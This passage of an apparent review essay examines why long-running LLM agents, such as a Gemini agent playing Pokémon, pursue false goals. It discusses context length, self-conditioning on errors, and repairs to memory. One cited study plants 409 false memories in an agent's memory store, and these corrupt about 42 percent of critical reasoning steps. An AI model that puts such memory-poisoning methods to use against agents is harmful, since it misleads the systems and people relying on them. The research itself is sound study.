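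| Edit | If false content does the damage | If length does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the false claim and keep the length the same | The agent drops the false goal | Little changes |
| Shorten the context and keep the false claim | The agent keeps pursuing the goal | The agent reasons better and may notice the mistake |

Both explanations could be partly right, in which case each edit would help a little.

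Zhang's harness repeatedly made the second edit, because each summary shortened the context and could keep a false claim. The search for the TEA probably lasted through several summaries. If so, shortening the context did not correct the false belief, although the summaries may have left the context too long.

Nobody made the first edit on Gemini, but *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a similar test on agents that build block towers and learn by writing notes in memory files. One agent had written that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent was among the worst builders in its group even though it knew how to obtain blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of the belief, its tallest tower became significantly taller. The test covered only one belief in one agent, but it is the most direct evidence that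 a false note can do damage by itself.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even if earlier errors don't affect later steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*t*. Its chance of success falls to *s* after about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. At 99 percent accuracy per step, it falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, after about 693. So a model can fail late in a task without having become less accurate.

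Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models do get worse. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

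They also measured whether each update was correct given the previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell over time too, so the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attributed to length. It fell further as they inserted more errors. They called this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

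The two effects responded differently to model size. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone hardly affected them over that many turns. They still got worse when the history contained errors, possibly because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

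Qwen3 models that reason before answering were an exception, showing no self-conditioning even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggested two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, and leaving their earlier reasoning out of the context may have made them approach each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

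Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions it could do in a single turn (120, against 2,176 for GPT-5), but did not test it for self-conditioning. If it behaves like the Qwen3 models, a log full of its own visible mistakes is probably not enough to explain its false goals.

### When the error becomes a premise

An error in a summary or a list of goals can be harder to correct than one in a log, because the original information may no longer be in the context. In the running-sum task, the dictionary and all the words were still there alongside the wrong answers, so a model that ignored its old answers could work out the right total. Gemini's conversation with the thirsty guard was gone once a summary replaced it, which left Gemini with no comparable source to check. It could reason carefully about where to find the TEA and still be wrong,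 because it was starting from a false premise.

The form of the statement also matters. A model can disregard a wrong total in a log when it gets a new question, because the total answers an old one, whereas "Find the TEA" is an instruction for the agent to act on now.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes this change in two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which turn conversations into lists of facts. The products rewrote tentative remarks as settled facts, and agents then acted on them. Marking the facts as uncertain did not prevent bad decisions. This is discouraging because an uncertainty label would be the easiest thing to add to Gemini's summaries.

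A model can follow a false memory even when it has the correct information. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent identified 61 as the correct answer to a problem, but doubled it and answered 122. This is a single illustrative case, but it resembles what may have happened with the guard, whose real wish was probably in Gemini's training data.

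According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), 70 to 90 percent of models' errors in multi-turn conversations came from mistakes in their earlier replies. The models often stuck to their old reasoning even after the user explicitly corrected it. This fits the LessWrong anecdote in which Gemini left the maze floor despite Zhang's instruction to stay.

So reasoning probably protects a model much better from imitating its old errors than from believing them. Nobody has tested this directly by giving one reasoning model the same error in a log, in a summary and as a goal.

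### What length does without any false statements

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length with nothing false in the context. They inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems. Separately, they asked the models to recite each problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it.

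The models could usually find the information they needed in a long input. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percent. Across five models, performance fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as inputs grew, even where the models could recite everything they needed.

Du and colleagues then removed other possible causes:

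- They replaced the irrelevant essays with blank space. The two small open models, Llama and Mistral, still lost at least 7 percent at 30,000 tokens.
- They moved the information next to the question, with the blank space before both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent.
- They masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it at all. On programming problems, Llama's score fell from 57.3 to 7.3 percent.

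One test masked the padding and another removed the large gap between the information and the question, but no test did both. Together, they are still strong evidence that length can hurt these two small models. The evidence is much weaker for Gemini. With 30,000 blank tokens, the older Gemini 2.0 lost nothing on sums of variables, 3.9 points on general knowledge and 1.8 on programming, and it gained 6.2 on school mathematics.

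Zhang's agent often had far more than 30,000 tokens in its context, so tests at greater lengths are more relevant. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) gave agents easy tasks with step-by-step instructions and added up to 200,000 random tokens. It reported that models with context windows of one to two million tokens lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, including on harmless tasks.

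That headline describes Grok 4 Fast best. On harmless tasks, its score dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 80 to 40 percent, but only at 200,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 10 points. The agents did not all begin to fail at the same context length, so we can't tell from these results where Gemini did.

The company Chroma tested 18 models, including the Gemini 2.5 family, for *Context Rot* (2025). The models answered questions about old conversations, using either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the model families did better with the short version. Reasoning improved the results for both versions but did not close the gap. The long version also contained misleading passages and required the models to find the relevant ones, so length was not the only difference.

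Length therefore probably made Gemini a worse planner and may have made it less likely to notice a contradiction. But length can't explain why the agent looked for TEA in particular, because random padding makes a model fail in many different ways rather than in the same way for hours, as a false goal does.

The content of a long context matters even when none of it is false. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting a list of codes the model had already seen disrupted a running count 2.6 times as much as inserting a longer block of text. The result was not significant after the strictest statistical correction, so it is only suggestive.

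### Context rot in search agents

The experiments described so far used artificial tasks. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. "Context rot" is a common name for a model's loss of ability as its context grows.

Xia and colleagues tested four large open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Long before the windows were full, the agents gave up or offered wrong answers that they described as unconfirmed. They also did this on questions that the same model usually answered correctly in other attempts.

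To separate length from content, Xia and colleagues had a language model label each step of a search as a struggle or not. Searches with more struggling ended in these failures more often than others of similar length, and longer searches did so more often than shorter ones with a similar amount of struggling. This gives some support to both explanations, but a harder question could cause a longer search, more struggling and a failure.

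Telling the agents to continue hardly helped. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, the share of these failures for GLM-4.7 fell from 58.2 to 57.8 percent. Changing the context worked much better. Xia and colleagues tried seven ways to do this, including summaries, deleting old search results, and handing parts of the search to sub-agents that return only their conclusions. With sub-agents, the average accuracy of Qwen3.5 rose from 54.4 to 64.9 percent. But sub-agents were the worst of the seven methods for GLM-4.7, which did best with summaries triggered by length (60.4 percent, up from 51.8).

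Despite the gains, Qwen3.5 with sub-agents made 57.4 tool calls per question on BrowseComp instead of 21.7, and 30.4 percent of its searches ended without an answer, up from none. The shorter context led the agents to search for longer.

That is useful when the answer exists, but Gemini should have given up its search for TEA much earlier. A remedy that erases the record of failed searches could easily have prolonged it.

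### Dropping history

The simplest repair is to delete old text. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma3 12B, a model without reasoning, using a sliding window that keeps only the most recent turns. The smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate.

This worked because the running sum needs only the latest total and the next word, but in Pokémon a guard's remark can matter thousands of turns later. A sliding window also would not have fixed the main problem in Gemini's case. It would have removed the guard's words but kept the false goal, which the harness stored separately from the messages.

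*Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) shows how much an agent can lose by forgetting everything. On multi-step research questions, the small model Qwen3-8B got 9.5 percent right with no record of its previous steps and 20.5 percent with the full record. It did best, at 33.9 percent, with a system that scored memories by usefulness and left out the low-scoring ones.

Dao and colleagues acknowledged, however, that a misleading memory can keep a high usefulness score if it seems to lead to success. When they planted 409 false memories among 1,118, their system did better than a plain history, but the false memories still compromised about 42 percent of the critical reasoning steps.

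Restarting with a clean context after a failure is a more drastic version of the same idea. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, modelled agents that retry with the failed attempt still in their context. In the best fit to the data, each step was 7.1 times as likely to fail as in a clean context. This suggests a large benefit from clearing the context, but *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found that a fresh context changed how coding agents failed without making them succeed more often. Clearing the context also discards what the agent learned about why the attempt failed, as *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out.

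Keeping even a model's old reasoning in the context can help. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), Qwen3 models were about 2 to 5 percent better at using tools over several turns when their earlier reasoning was kept. Sinha and colleagues had suggested that removing it might protect models from their own errors, so whether to keep it may depend on how often it is right.

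A gentler method is to have the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the copy alone. Du and colleagues found that, with about 26,000 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The method works well against length but does not correct false content. If the long text contains the false claim that the guard wants TEA, an accurate copy will contain it too.

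### Checking claims against the game

Asking the model to check itself is unlikely to be enough. Sinha and colleagues told their models to verify the running total at every turn. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their performance then dropped more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved. They often failed at the check, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating the total. Guidance Gemini's task was harder, because it had to check claims about a game without a dictionary to look them up in.

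A better check would use evidence that the model didn't write. The harness could store each important claim with its source and a way to test it. For "Fly can reach the Power Plant", the test is to read through the menu once. For "the guard wants TEA", the entry would include the guard's words, which do not mention TEA, and the test could be to offer him a different drink.

No quick test could rule out the TEA itself, so the harness would also need a rule for when to question a goal that has produced nothing. Testing uses up turns, and an agent that tested every note would make little progress, so it would make sense to test the claims behind the current goal first.

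Nobody seems to have tested this repair in a controlled experiment in a game like Pokémon. The closest evidence is the Power Plant loop, which ended when the game contradicted the agent's belief about Fly. One episode can't show how often such contradictions work.

### Letting the model edit its memory

Karten and colleagues automated the repairs that Zhang had made to the harness by hand. In their system, Continual Harness, a model called the Refiner makes these repairs while the game continues.

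The agent starts with screenshots, a text map of the visible area and the buttons. At regular intervals, the Refiner reads the recent play and looks for loops, failed tool calls, stalled goals and missed chances to explore. It then makes four rounds of edits:

1. It rewrites the system prompt in response to the failures.
2. It creates, changes or deletes sub-agents for recurring tasks.
3. It turns successful sequences of actions into reusable skills and repairs faulty code.
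4. It adds missing memories, updates outdated ones and lowers the priority of those about places the agent has left.

The fourth round could in principle remove a false belief. But the Refiner is the same model as the player, so it may share the player's misconceptions, as Guidance Gemini did. It also works mainly from recent play, which may not include the event that caused an old belief.

Karten and colleagues tested the system on Pokémon Emerald with three Gemini 3 models. They counted how many of 31 milestones each run reached on the way through the third gym, and compared the results with those of a minimal harness that had no memory, skills or sub-agents.

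| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 in the best variant; the others varied widely |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at a similar or higher cost |

The costs and completion rates for Pro are medians. The system cut costs by about 40 percent with the strongest model without lowering the completion rate, but with the weakest model it did worse than no editing. Karten and colleagues concluded that a model has to be capable enough to use the parts it builds. A weak editor may also fill the context with bad instructions, but they did not test this.

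Most of the improvement came from navigation. At the start, the agent's routes were nearly 50 percent longer than the best possible ones, and the Refiner soon reduced this excess to less than 10 percent. Navigation problems gave it a clear signal, since a bad route wastes button presses and a broken tool produces an error, whereas a false belief about what a guard wants gives no such signal.

The Emerald results are weak evidence for or against memory repair, because the agents rarely consulted their memories and most entries went unused. The comparison also wasn't designed to measure repair, since the minimal harness had no stored memory to poison. Karten and colleagues did not count false memories or record how long they lasted. They could test repair by planting a known falsehood in the memory of two otherwise identical agents, turning the Refiner on for only one of them, and seeing which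 agent stops acting on the falsehood first.
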